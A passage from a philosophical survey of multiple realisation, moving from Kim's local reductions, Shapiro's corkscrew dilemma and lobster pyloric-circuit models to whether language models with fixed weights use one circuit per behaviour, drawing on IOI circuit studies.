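
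Endicott gives three reasons for thinking that human beings vary in this way. Neuroscientists have found specialised areas for language and perception, but nothing similar for higher-level thinking such as drawing an inference. Even language has no fixed place. Some adults use both hemispheres for it, and so do children until about the age of five. After damage, a function can move to a different part of the same person's brain.

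We could keep narrowing S to deal with such cases. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that if pain in human beings turned out to have several realisers, we could identify pain in human beings of sort X with one physical state and pain in human beings of sort Y with another. But if people differ from each other, we may need to speak of Sally's pain, and if her brain changes, of Sally's pain at 2 a.m. on 27 April 1991. Endicott argues that by this stage we are no longer talking about a type, because Sally's pain at that moment cannot occur more than once. The result is only that one particular pain is one particular brain event, which Fodor never denied.

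Frank Jackson, Robert Pargetter and Elizabeth Prior defended identities between mental and physical types that hold for just one organism at one time. Endicott replies that such types are useless to psychology because they explain nothing about other people or other times.

Kim can partly defend his view, because his laws are about structures, not named individuals. Someone else could in principle have a brain that fits the description of Sally's, however detailed, and the law would apply to that person too. So the law doesn't have to be a statement about one event. But it could easily have only one actual instance, and it would then do badly by Kim's own standard that observing some instances of a law should support our expectations about others.

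Kim conceded that the structures might be so narrow, and apply to so few individuals, that they would no longer be worth studying. In his view this "would not change the metaphysics of the situation one bit", because each person's psychology would still depend on that person's neurobiology. That may be right, but a mechanism that exists only in Sally's brain on one night in April does little to help anyone understand pain.

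### Recovery after injury

Kim thought that the structures could often be as broad as a species. Neuroscientists look for the neural basis of mental states in humans generally, and he considered their shared belief that people don't differ hugely in this respect "probably well grounded". John Bickle, a philosopher of neuroscience, developed this reply further in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two findings in its favour. First, changes after brain damage follow a regular course, and the mechanisms behind them are similar in different species. Second, people may recover functions such as speech or limb movement, but the recovered function is usually much worse than the original.

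The first finding makes the problem of narrowing less severe. If a certain kind of damage usually leads to the same kind of reorganisation, one law can cover all patients with that damage. We then need one structure for each common pattern of recovery, far fewer than one for each person at each moment. But the law for these patients would still involve a different physical state from the law for everyone else, so this approach accommodates multiple realisation and doesn't refute it.

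Whether the second finding matters depends on how finely we divide mental states into kinds. The reply succeeds if we count fluent and halting speech as different functions, because then the patient has lost one and acquired another, and nothing has been multiply realised. It fails if we count both as speech. We would normally say that someone with a poor memory still remembers things, so a drop in performance can't settle the matter on its own. The reply also doesn't apply to some changes. Endicott's entry in the Macmillan *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* mentions that ordinary sensory experience refines the brain's wiring and creates differences between individuals, without any injury or loss of function.

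### Different realisers in an unchanged brain

None of this addresses Horgan's suggestion that a mental state's realisers might vary in one person while the structure of the nervous system stays fixed. If Horgan is right, Kim cannot use his usual response.

Suppose that someone has the same belief on Monday and Tuesday, and that his brain has the same structure on both days. On Monday firing pattern P1 realises the belief and P2 doesn't occur. On Tuesday P2 realises it and P1 doesn't occur. The law "if x has structure S, then x has the belief if and only if x is in P1" is false, because on Tuesday he has the belief without being in P1. The same law with P2 in place of P1 is false because on Monday he has the belief without being in P2. Choosing a narrower S doesn't help, since his brain has the same structure on both days.

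If we included the firing patterns themselves in the structure, the Monday law would be true but uninformative. It would apply only to people who are already in P1, and its content would be that such people have the belief just when they are in P1.

The other option is to let P be a disjunction, so that the person has the belief if and only if he is in P1 or P2. Kim allows this for "alternative mechanisms within a single system", where he says the physical side of the law may contain an "or". The formula then holds, but the problem of jade returns. If P1 and P2 are sufficiently unlike, then by Kim's own reasoning we can infer little about the belief on Tuesday from what we learn about it on Monday. His argument from causal powers would likewise divide this one person's belief into two kinds. Kim wanted human psychology to survive as a science even if general psychology did not, but human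 psychology could fail for the same reason.

McClamrock gives an example from computing of a real system that works like this. While a program runs, the computer may store one of its variables in fast memory at one moment and on disk at another, in compressed or uncompressed form. The program and the machine's wiring stay the same throughout, much as the weights of a trained network do. McClamrock says that the states that store the variable typically have nothing physical in common that they don't also share with the states that store other variables.

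One might reply that the computer has to keep track of where the variable is, so the total realiser consists of this record and the stored value together. But the record also changes each time the variable moves. The total realisers are alike in that the record leads the machine to the right value, which describes what they do, not what they are physically like. So the example seems to be a real case of different realisers in a fixed structure. It is weak evidence about brains, however, because engineers designed computers to move data around freely, and we have no comparable reason to think that a brain does this with beliefs.

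### One gas, countless arrangements

Bickle's answer to variation within one system was to return to temperature, this time in a single body of gas. The molecules constantly move and collide, so their positions and speeds are different from one moment to the next, while the temperature may stay the same. To take a tiny example, three molecules with kinetic energies of 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2, and so do three molecules with energies of 2, 2 and 2. At the finest level of description, then, a temperature has countless realisers in one sample of gas. Yet the reduction of temperature to molecular motion is a textbook case. Bickle concluded that even this kind of variation is no obstacle in principle to reduction. (Kim had made a similar point in 1972 about two samples of gas at the same temperature.)

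This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that variation within a system is enough to rule out reduction. But all those arrangements of molecules share a single physical quantity, their mean kinetic energy, which can be identified with the gas's temperature, and a brain may have no such shared quantity. Endicott's encyclopedia entry distinguishes two kinds of variability. Variability is *minimal* if different physical properties can each be enough for the higher-level state. It is *deep* if, in addition, no single physical property is present exactly when the state is. The realisers of a gas's temperature vary only minimally, while those of the variable in McClamrock's computer vary deeply if he is right.

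So how much Horgan's suggestion damages Kim's reply depends on which of these a belief resembles. If P1 and P2 are like two arrangements of gas molecules, neuroscientists may find a quantity they share, and Kim can put that quantity in his formula without an "or". A researcher who found two firing patterns behind one belief would therefore have to look for such a quantity before concluding that the person had two mechanisms.

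If there is no such quantity, reduction in a weaker sense is still possible. In 1981 Clifford Hooker, whose work Bickle built on, extended his theory of reduction to cover identities between single occurrences of higher-level and lower-level states. Kim's own later theory also gives less weight to "if and only if" laws. *Functional Reduction with a Third Step* (Endicott 2023) describes the theory's three steps: defining a state by its causal role, finding what fills that role, and explaining how it does so. For example, C-fibre stimulation fills the pain role in humans, and Jones's C-fibres are being stimulated now, so Jones is in pain now.

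This explanation of Jones's pain today would be just as good if a different physical state filled the role in Jones tomorrow. But we would then need a second explanation for tomorrow's pain, and no single physical state would be the mechanism of pain in Jones.

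## The case that different realisers are rarer than they look

Kim accepted that mental states have different realisers in different creatures, but disputed what follows from this. Since the 1990s, other philosophers have doubted that different realisers are very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the doubt to Nick Zangwill, who pointed out in 1992 that species differ in their senses and bodies. Their mental states therefore have different causes and effects, unless we describe those states very roughly. Under a more precise description, a human and an octopus may not share any mental state that two mechanisms could realise.

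These sceptics mostly ask whether mental states *actually* have several kinds of realiser, rather than whether they could. Umut Baysan objected in 2018 that some philosophers still care about whether they could. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who have developed the sceptical case in most detail, replied that claims about possibility also need evidence, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases.

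### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), Bechtel and Mundale approached the question by looking at how neuroscientists tell one brain area from another. In a fuller 1999 version, they criticised defenders of multiple realisation for sorting mental states and brain states at different levels of detail.

Suppose we say that a person and a monkey are in the same mental state because both see something red, ignoring how quickly each notices it and which shades each can tell apart. If we then compare their brains neuron by neuron, we will find differences and count two realisers of one mental state. Almost any pair of animals would give this result, because we sorted mental states roughly and brain states finely. If we had sorted brain states roughly too, perhaps by which broad areas are active, we might have found one realiser. Sorting both finely might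 have given us two mental states with one realiser each.

Bechtel and Mundale used research on vision to argue that mental and neural types match across species when both are described at the same level of detail. Neuroscientists have used brain maps to break vision down into simpler functions. They drew those maps partly by asking what each area does and partly by comparing species, and they study macaques to learn how humans see. Bechtel and Mundale argued that this work assumes different species process visual information by a common mechanism, and that its success is a reason to believe the assumption.

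In 2008 Shapiro, himself a sceptic about multiple realisability, found a gap in this argument. The brain areas that Bechtel and Mundale compared are homologous, meaning the species inherited them from a common ancestor, so we would expect them to work alike. He thought we should look instead for different brains that produce similar vision.

Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, object to the appeal to successful research. They reconstruct it as follows:

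1. If neural properties multiply realise psychological properties, then neuroscience and psychology do not constrain each other's theories.
2. Neuroscience and psychology do constrain each other's theories.
3. Therefore, neural properties do not multiply realise psychological properties.

Aizawa and Gillett accept the second premise and reject the first. Whatever realises a property has to be able to produce it, so scientists can use a well-confirmed theory of either the property or its realiser to test theories of the other. For example, nerve cells have channels that let potassium through quickly and keep other ions out. A biochemist can reject any theory of a channel's proteins that would make this impossible, even if several different protein arrangements would allow it. Aizawa and Gillett also cite Brian Keeley's work on electric fish, which avoid jamming one another's electrical signals.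 This ability evolved more than once, with different neural mechanisms, yet research on the mechanisms and on the behaviour has informed both.

This reply doesn't answer the charge of mismatched grain. But the charge is hard to apply, because minds and brains have no common scale of grain. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on the Brains Blog, notes that we can order psychological properties from coarse to fine, as in vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision (colour vision with three types of receptor). It then asks what the corresponding series would be for the brain.

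Comparing mechanisms in finer detail does not always reveal more realisers. Bickle argued in 2003 that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all turn short-term memories into long-term ones through the same chain of molecular signals, although their brains are very different. Experimenters have altered a single protein in the chain and produced animals that have intact short-term memory but cannot form long-term memories. Aizawa answered in 2007 that the proteins in the chain, and the genes that code for them, differ between species. So long-term memory formation seems to have many realisers if we compare brain structures, one if we compare signalling pathways, and many again if we compare the exact make-up of the proteins.

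### The corkscrew dilemma

In 2000 Shapiro asked which differences between realisers should count. Take two waiter's corkscrews of the same design, one made of steel and the other of aluminium. Both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork, so the difference doesn't matter to the job, and Shapiro concluded that these are not two realisations of a corkscrew. Now compare either of them with a device that pushes a hollow needle through the cork and pumps in air until the cork pops out. This looks much more like doing the same thing in a different way. But Shapiro posed a dilemma for anyone who wants to call it multiple realisation:

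- If two realisers share many of the properties that enable them to do the job, they are not different realisations.
- If they share few or none of those properties, then few or no laws are true of both, and we lose our reason for putting them in one scientific kind.

Shapiro called the laws that remain in the second case "numbingly dull". One is that all mousetraps can catch mice. His argument resembles Kim's argument from causal powers, except that Shapiro considers only the powers that matter to the function.

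In 2008, Colin Klein gave a similar example from materials science. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but little of what scientists have learned about brittle steel is true of brittle glass. "Brittle" therefore seems a poor category for making predictions about new materials.

Shapiro's dilemma is less secure than it looks, because there is a middle ground between "many" and "few". Two realisers might share enough to obey some interesting laws and still differ enough to count as different ways of doing the job. Whether the shared laws are dull is also an empirical question. Shepard's law about how animals generalise from one stimulus to another is interesting, and he derived it without mentioning any particular physiology. If a creature with a very different brain obeyed it, the second half of the dilemma would fail for that case.

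### Testing a claimed case

In 2004, Mark Couch proposed a test for claims of multiple realisation. Anyone making such a claim has to show both that the physical states are of different types and that the functional properties are of the same type. The claim fails if either condition is false, and which one is false may vary from case to case.

Couch applied the test to the eyes of octopuses and primates, which have different light-sensitive pigments, different retinas and different ways of focusing. These differences also affect what the eyes do, since octopus and primate eyes respond to different light and have different reaction times. Their functions are similar, but the argument against the identity theory needs them to be the same. Putnam had used octopus and mammal eyes as an example of evolution producing almost the same structure twice. His description is compatible with Couch's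 because it is coarser. There is one function and one structure at Putnam's grain and two of each at Couch's, so neither grain gives one function with two realisers.

But the test can be too strict. If every difference in reaction time counts as a difference in function, then two people with slightly different eyesight don't share the function of seeing, and psychologists can hardly generalise across people.

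Polger and Shapiro have tried to say more exactly which differences matter. Their conditions from 2012 come to this, for two systems A and B and a psychological function:

1. Psychologists put A and B in the same kind.
2. Neuroscientists put A and B in different kinds.
3. The features that lead neuroscientists to separate A and B are among those that lead psychologists to group them together.
4. The neural differences between A and B go beyond the individual differences that psychologists already recognise between them.

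The cork removers show what the third condition means, although it sounds paradoxical. One has a lever and the other an air pump, and these parts both distinguish the two devices and enable each to remove corks. Polger and Shapiro describe the required pattern by saying that the two systems must be "differently the same". A difference in colour doesn't meet this condition.

Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition addresses a case from Aizawa and Gillett (2011). People with normal colour vision don't all have the same light-sensitive proteins in their cones, so normal colour vision seems to have several realisers. Polger and Shapiro reply that the variation in the proteins is not distinct from the variation in how these people see colours, so the slightly different realisers are realising slightly different abilities.

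In a more dramatic case, experimenters rerouted nerve fibres in developing ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see. But they did significantly worse than normal ferrets on visual tests, so it is doubtful that their auditory cortex had the same function as a normal visual cortex. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that it had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a visual cortex, so the realisers may not have been so different either.

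Polger and Shapiro accept that there are some real cases. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they agree that camera eyes, like ours, and the compound eyes of insects realise the same function differently. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the opposite verdict for their 2012 paper.) They claim only that such cases are fairly rare, and too rare in psychology to refute a modest identity theory. Endicott complained in 2017 that they offer few if any examples of the identities this theory is about. The complaint is fair, because showing that a supposed case of multiple realisation fails does not identify a single physical kind that goes with the mental state.

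If the evidence is this weak, why do most philosophers still believe in multiple realisation? In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro suggest that it is because these philosophers think of minds as computers, and the same program can run on many kinds of hardware. But they point out that a process can resemble computing without being computing. We can describe digestion as a function that takes undigested food as input and gives digested food as output, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer.

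### Wholes and their parts

Carl Gillett argued in 2003 that Shapiro had begged the question by assuming the wrong account of realisation, which Gillett calls the *flat* view. On this view, a realised property and its realiser belong to the same individual, and the realiser itself has the powers that define the realised property. Different realisers then seem bound to have different powers.

On Gillett's *dimensioned* view, the realisers can belong to the parts of a thing and the realised property to the whole. The parts' properties realise a property of the whole when the parts' powers give the whole the powers that define that property, and not the other way round. Aizawa and Gillett's main example is the potassium channel, which is made of several protein sub-units that shift position when the electrical charge changes and so form a gate. The channel has the power to let potassium through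 quickly while blocking other ions because of how the sub-units are shaped and arranged, though no single sub-unit has that power.

If realisation works this way in the sciences, both Kim and Shapiro face a problem. Two wholes could have exactly the same power even though their parts have quite different powers, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. The realisers would differ in ways that matter to the function, and there could still be interesting laws about the wholes. Aizawa developed this point in 2013, using the term *compensatory differences* for cases where a change in one part makes up for a change in another. Such cases can also meet Couch's requirement that the functions be the same, not merely similar.

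Aizawa and Gillett think this happens at every level of organisation, from the proteins in a neuron up to human thought and social life. A difference at one level may disappear at the next. Two versions of a protein might make equally good channels, for instance, and two mixtures of channels might make neurons that fire alike.

For human psychology, they argue that different neural properties often realise the same psychological property, both in different people and in one person. They draw on studies of V1, the first cortical area to process visual signals, in macaques, cats and mice. Neurons in V1 respond to lines at particular angles, and their arrangement varies between animals of the same species, as does the size of the bands of tissue that serve the left and right eyes. Even in adults, a small percentage of the spines on which neurons receive signals appear or disappear over a period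 of months.

Aizawa and Gillett admit that nobody can yet connect these variations to a particular cognitive ability. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the variations in V1 are more like the difference between a lever corkscrew and an air-pump corkscrew, or between a steel one and an aluminium one. The dimensioned view seems to count even the two metals as a case of multiple realisation, since different atoms, bonded differently, make each corkscrew rigid. Multiple realisation is then very common, but less of a threat to reductionism. Polger and Shapiro note that the view is "broadly reductive" and so doesn't give psychology the kind of independence that Fodor wanted. Aizawa and Gillett deliberately take no position on reduction.

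In biology, *degeneracy* means that structurally different parts perform the same function, which is close to multiple realisation. Carrie Figdor argued in 2010 that the way cognitive neuroscientists use the term makes multiple realisation a serious empirical hypothesis, though she accepts only some cases of degeneracy as multiple realisation. Brain scans sometimes show different areas active in different people doing the same task, or in one person doing it on different occasions. The variation within one person comes closest to being evidence for Horgan's suggestion that realisers might vary in an unchanged brain, but the person may have approached the task differently the second time.

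### Twenty million stomach circuits

The best-studied example of degeneracy is a circuit that controls part of a crustacean's stomach. The circuit, in a small cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion, produces the *pyloric rhythm*. Three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, repeating the sequence about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. Biologists can measure both the rhythm and the circuit far more precisely than anyone can measure a belief and its realiser, although the rhythm is not a mental state.

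Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified computer model of the circuit from three neurons: a pacemaker and two followers, known as LP and PY. The pacemaker inhibits both followers, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends, LP first and then PY. Seven inhibitory synapses connect the cells. The researchers used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mixture of ion channels. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six, from zero up to the strongest that would make any difference. The number of possible circuits is therefore

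5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and they simulated all of them. In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%, the cells fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter standard, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, fell within the normal range for real animals. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and every synapse but one took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was almost always weak.

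Biologists have also measured severalfold differences between real animals in the channels of the same neuron. But the model leaves out two types of cell and simplifies the others, and its success doesn't show that living lobsters use the whole range. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues use their own experiments and models to critically examine whether real circuits vary so much. Prinz and colleagues themselves suggest that fewer of their circuits might pass if they also had to work under the chemicals that modulate the circuit in an animal.

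Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may come apart when something disturbs them. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested this on 100 models with similar rhythms and very different *conductances*. A conductance measures how easily current flows through a type of channel or a synapse, and each model had 34 of them. The researchers multiplied conductances by random factors, using the rule

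new conductance = old conductance × (1 + δu)

where u is a random number between −1 and 1 and δ sets the size of the disturbance. With δ = 0.2, for example, each conductance changes by up to 20%. They tried 1,000 random changes for each value of δ, and did this separately for the channels within the cells and for the synapses. All 100 models lost their rhythm more easily when the channels changed than when the synapses did, but some models were much more robust than others.

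Living tissue provides similar evidence. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, describe a 2021 experiment by Powell and colleagues on two circuits in the crab's stomach system. The circuits worked alike in normal conditions and under one disturbance, but diverged under another.

### Do the stomach circuits count?

On Aizawa and Gillett's view, the rhythm is clearly multiply realised, at least in the models. The rhythm belongs to the whole circuit, whose parts are cells and synapses, and different combinations of these parts produce it because the parts compensate for one another.

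Many different circuits still produce similar rhythms when the rhythms are described more finely, which counts against the charge of mismatched grain. Prinz and colleagues picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and for each they collected every circuit within 10% of it on all 15 features of the rhythm. This gave groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapses still varied in strength over the full range within each group. A sceptic can instead describe the circuits more coarsely. They all have the same three types of cell and depend on inhibition and rebound, so perhaps they share one mechanism with many settings. But some working circuits lack certain connections altogether, so even their wiring diagrams differ.

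The conductances affect the rhythm, so in Shapiro's terms they are not like the colour of a corkscrew. He could say that only the balance between them matters, and that the working circuits are alike in that balance. If we count the circuits as different realisers, his dilemma implies that they should have only dull laws in common, which seems false. Nearly all the working circuits must have a weak synapse from LP to PY, an informative generalisation that agrees with measurements in real animals.

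The circuits seem to meet three of Polger and Shapiro's four conditions, if we let biologists who study the rhythm stand in for psychologists. They produce the same kind of rhythm, the differences between them help to produce it, and those differences are much larger than the differences between the rhythms. It is less clear that they meet the remaining condition, that neuroscientists must put them in different kinds. Prinz and colleagues describe both "widely disparate sets of underlying mechanisms" and different parameters in one network. Whether the strength of a synapse is part of a circuit's structure or just a setting depends on how finely we choose to describe the circuit. Paclet and Duprat point out that a 2024 review by Albantakis and colleagues treats it as part of the structure without discussing the choice. Mazviita Chirimuuta, who studies how biologists think about function,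 argued in 2018 that the fourth condition, which compares the two sets of differences, would probably exclude many biological systems that keep working despite changes in their parts, and that it may therefore miss something interesting about living things.

The result of Couch's test depends on how we define the function. If the function is to produce the rhythm in normal conditions, many of the circuits have very nearly the same function. If it also includes maintaining the rhythm when conditions change, their functions differ, because some circuits are more robust than others. Paclet and Duprat instead treat such divergence as evidence of degeneracy. They count circuits that always succeed and fail together as duplicates, and think only a disturbance that makes some fail while others keep working can show that the circuits are degenerate. The same experiment can therefore count for or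 against multiple realisation, unless researchers specify beforehand which conditions the function covers.

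## Whether fixed weights give a network one mechanism for each behaviour

Nervous systems keep changing, so a biologist who finds the mechanism of a behaviour can't be sure that the same animal will still use it next month. A neural network's weights normally stay the same once training ends, so researchers might naturally expect each of its behaviours to have one mechanism that they can find once and then rely on.

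### The case for one mechanism

Variation over time requires a change of structure, and a network with fixed weights has no such change. Kim's local reduction therefore ought to apply, with a particular set of weights W as the structure:

If a network has weights W, then it is doing M if and only if it is in P.

Here M might be "working out who received the drink" and P a pattern of activity in certain attention heads.

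Kim's laws each cover one kind of structure, and if that structure is so narrow that it fits only Sally's brain on one night, we can't test the law on new instances. A law about the weights W would also be narrow, but we could keep testing it, because we can copy W to thousands of machines and run it on as many prompts as we like.

A network's activations also depend on nothing but its weights and its input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe a language model as a causal system in which only the input comes from outside and every activation follows from it. (A model often picks its next word at random, but only after it has computed a probability for each candidate.)

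Researchers often talk as if the conclusion were true. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, point out that papers commonly refer to "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit". IOI stands for *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in 2022, in a small language model called GPT-2 small. They described an algorithm with three main steps:

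1. Some heads detect that one name, John, has occurred twice.
2. *S-inhibition heads* pass this on, so that later heads pay less attention to John (the "S" is for "subject").
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

Much of what researchers know about whether circuits vary comes from this one task.

### Why fixed weights don't settle the matter

A network's weights fix a function from inputs to activations, and different inputs can produce the same answer through different parts of the network. The argument that fixed weights give each behaviour one mechanism depends on the mistaken assumption that one structure provides only one route from input to output.

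A tiny network is enough to show this. It has one input, x, and two hidden units. Unit A outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Unit B outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two, which gives the distance of x from zero:

| x | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | **3** |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | **3** |

The network outputs 3 for both 3 and −3, but a different unit produces the output in each case. If we ablate unit A, the network gives the wrong answer for 3 and still gives the right answer for −3. Horgan suggested this kind of variation for brains, and it makes the law "the output is 3 if and only if unit A is at 3" false.

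We could count both units as parts of one larger mechanism, as with the chip that switches between two sets of gates. But a researcher who has tested only positive numbers and reports that unit A is the mechanism would still have missed the other unit.

Networks do differ from Horgan's imagined brain in one way. If the complete input is the same on two occasions, the activations are the same too, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A network can therefore take a different route only if it is reading something different. Three things can differ while the weights stay fixed:

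- **The input.** Two prompts can pose the same problem in different words, or with the names in a different order.
- **The context already processed.** Attention heads read from earlier positions, so the same sentence can produce different activations after a page of dialogue and after a page of computer code.
- **Text that the model has generated.** Each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that a model answers the same question twice, and by chance begins one answer with a calculation and the other with a guess. From then on it is processing two different texts, and it may reach the same conclusion by different routes.

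Training, fine-tuning and later updates change the weights. These changes, which can continue after release, are the true counterpart of variation over time in a brain. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most language models in use undergo continued training or fine-tuning. A circuit found in one version may be out of date in the next, even if the product has kept its name.

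### Circuits during training

Tigges and colleagues studied how much circuits change as a model's weights change during training. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with 154 released versions of each model, saved at points from before the first training step to the last. They looked at models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and searched each saved version for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance on a task.

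The roles of individual heads were quite unstable. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. A *successor head* raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The model's main successor head lost this role towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it on. The model's performance on the tasks remained steady throughout.

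To find out whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the trained model performs the IOI task, then measured how much each step of that algorithm mattered in earlier versions of the model. They did this by dividing the effect of ablating the heads that should carry out the step by the effect of ablating every head that could have played a part in it. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

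So the mechanism varies over time if we identify it by its heads, but varies little or not at all if we identify it by the steps of the algorithm. This resembles the case of patients who recover language in the right hemisphere, except that here researchers could check whether the new location works the same way as the old one. It also gives Kim's approach some support, because one description of the algorithm covers a long series of different structures.

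The evidence is limited, though, because the scores only measure how far a model follows an algorithm that the researchers chose in advance. With a score of 70%, something else could also contribute to the behaviour, and it could change without anyone noticing. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. They did not study fine-tuning.

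Networks of the same design can vary when trained from different random starting points. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared nine such runs at each of four Pythia model sizes, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens in every run, but their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing. Trott measured where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the output.

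### Families of circuits within one task

The experiments that bear most directly on Horgan's suggestion compare different prompts in one trained model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. The method starts from the components that directly raise the score of the correct answer. For each attention head among them, it identifies the earlier components that caused the head to attend where it did, and it continues backwards in the same way. The links in the resulting circuit are *signals*, small parts of one component's output that influence a later head.

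The researchers wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, using 15 different wordings. In half of them the recipient's name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the other half it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, and measured how different any two circuits are with the formula

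distance = 1 − (links in both circuits ÷ links in either circuit)

If two circuits have 100 links each and share 50 of them, they have 150 distinct links in total, and the distance between them is 1 − 50/150, or about 0.67.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many small groups that matched the wording rather than the order. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, the circuits tended only weakly to separate by order, and several groups mixed both orders and wordings.

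Franco and colleagues also compared the GPT-2 circuits. The same name-mover head is at work in both groups, but it receives very different signals. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark her name with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover responds to that mark. When the recipient comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, and the circuit relies instead on more general cues about sentence structure. Other parts of the circuits match closely, and in at least one case two different heads carry nearly the same information, one for each order of the names.

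This is the best evidence so far that a language model with fixed weights can perform one task in more than one way. The groups in GPT-2 correspond to a feature of the prompts that the tracing method had no information about, so they are unlikely to be noise. But several things make it less than conclusive:

- The groups become more distinct the more finely the circuits are divided. They are clearer for signals than for connections, and clearer for connections than for whole components. Someone who counts only components will see much more overlap.
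- The method traces why heads attend where they do, but does not trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal. Two circuits that look different might depend on the same earlier computation.
- The descriptions of the signals come from language models, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. By their test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small have a description that fits better than chance, and only 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B.

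Some differences between groups are also minor. In Pythia, for example, one wording contains the word "to" twice ("commuting to the station … gave a snack to"), and the circuit includes an extra step that marks the second "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. It seems more natural to call this one mechanism with an optional step than two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that circuits can differ in structure and still carry out the same computation. A good test would be to insert the "second item" signal from one prompt into another prompt with the names in the opposite order. If the two methods are really different, the signal should steer the model towards the wrong name.

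Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages when they applied the same method to mGPT, a multilingual model, using 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Mostly the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese overlapping the most. Whether mGPT has one mechanism for this task or four again depends partly on how finely mechanisms are distinguished.

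### Where the published circuit fails

If a task has several mechanisms and a published circuit contains only one, the circuit should do badly on some prompts. An average score can hide these failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore looks for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. It measures the difference with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

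One study ran circuits on their own by replacing the contribution of every connection outside the circuit with its value from another prompt. It tested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit on a million pairs, made by combining 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. The divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. In the worst case, Sean and Tiffany have gone to a house, and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model continues with "Tiffany", and the circuit with "them".

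Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with replacement prompts that always mentioned the same object and place as the original prompt, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso at first allowed any combination. They defend this by arguing that, according to the published explanation, the object and place play no part in finding the recipient. With matched prompts, the average divergence fell to 0.59, so most of it had come from the mismatch. The largest value was still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In one prompt where the circuit failed, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The full model gives "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit gives "Jacob".

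Such failures can't be due to a general defect in the test, because a circuit for a different task never diverged by more than 0.60 with matched prompts. That task was to complete a range of years with a later year.

The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when the prompt mentions something romantic. If so, GPT-2 small would have a second route that it uses only for some prompts. A simpler possibility is that the missing components contribute to every answer but matter more for some objects than for others. The circuit would then be an incomplete account of a single mechanism. To choose between these explanations, we would have to find out which components the model uses for the kiss and necklace prompts and whether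 it also uses them for the rest.

Another test of the published account is to use prompts that break its assumptions. The algorithm works only if the giver's name occurs more often than the recipient's. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a prompt with an extra sentence, "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice before the blank. In another, Mary's name occurs three times and John's twice. An algorithm that suppresses the most frequent name would then give "John", although "Mary" is still correct. A model that answers "Mary" to such a prompt can't be using the algorithm in that form. It might switch to a different method for these prompts, or it might use a more general method for every prompt, which the original prompts were too simple to reveal.

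### Self-repair after ablation

The backup heads that become active after an ablation look like direct evidence of a second mechanism.

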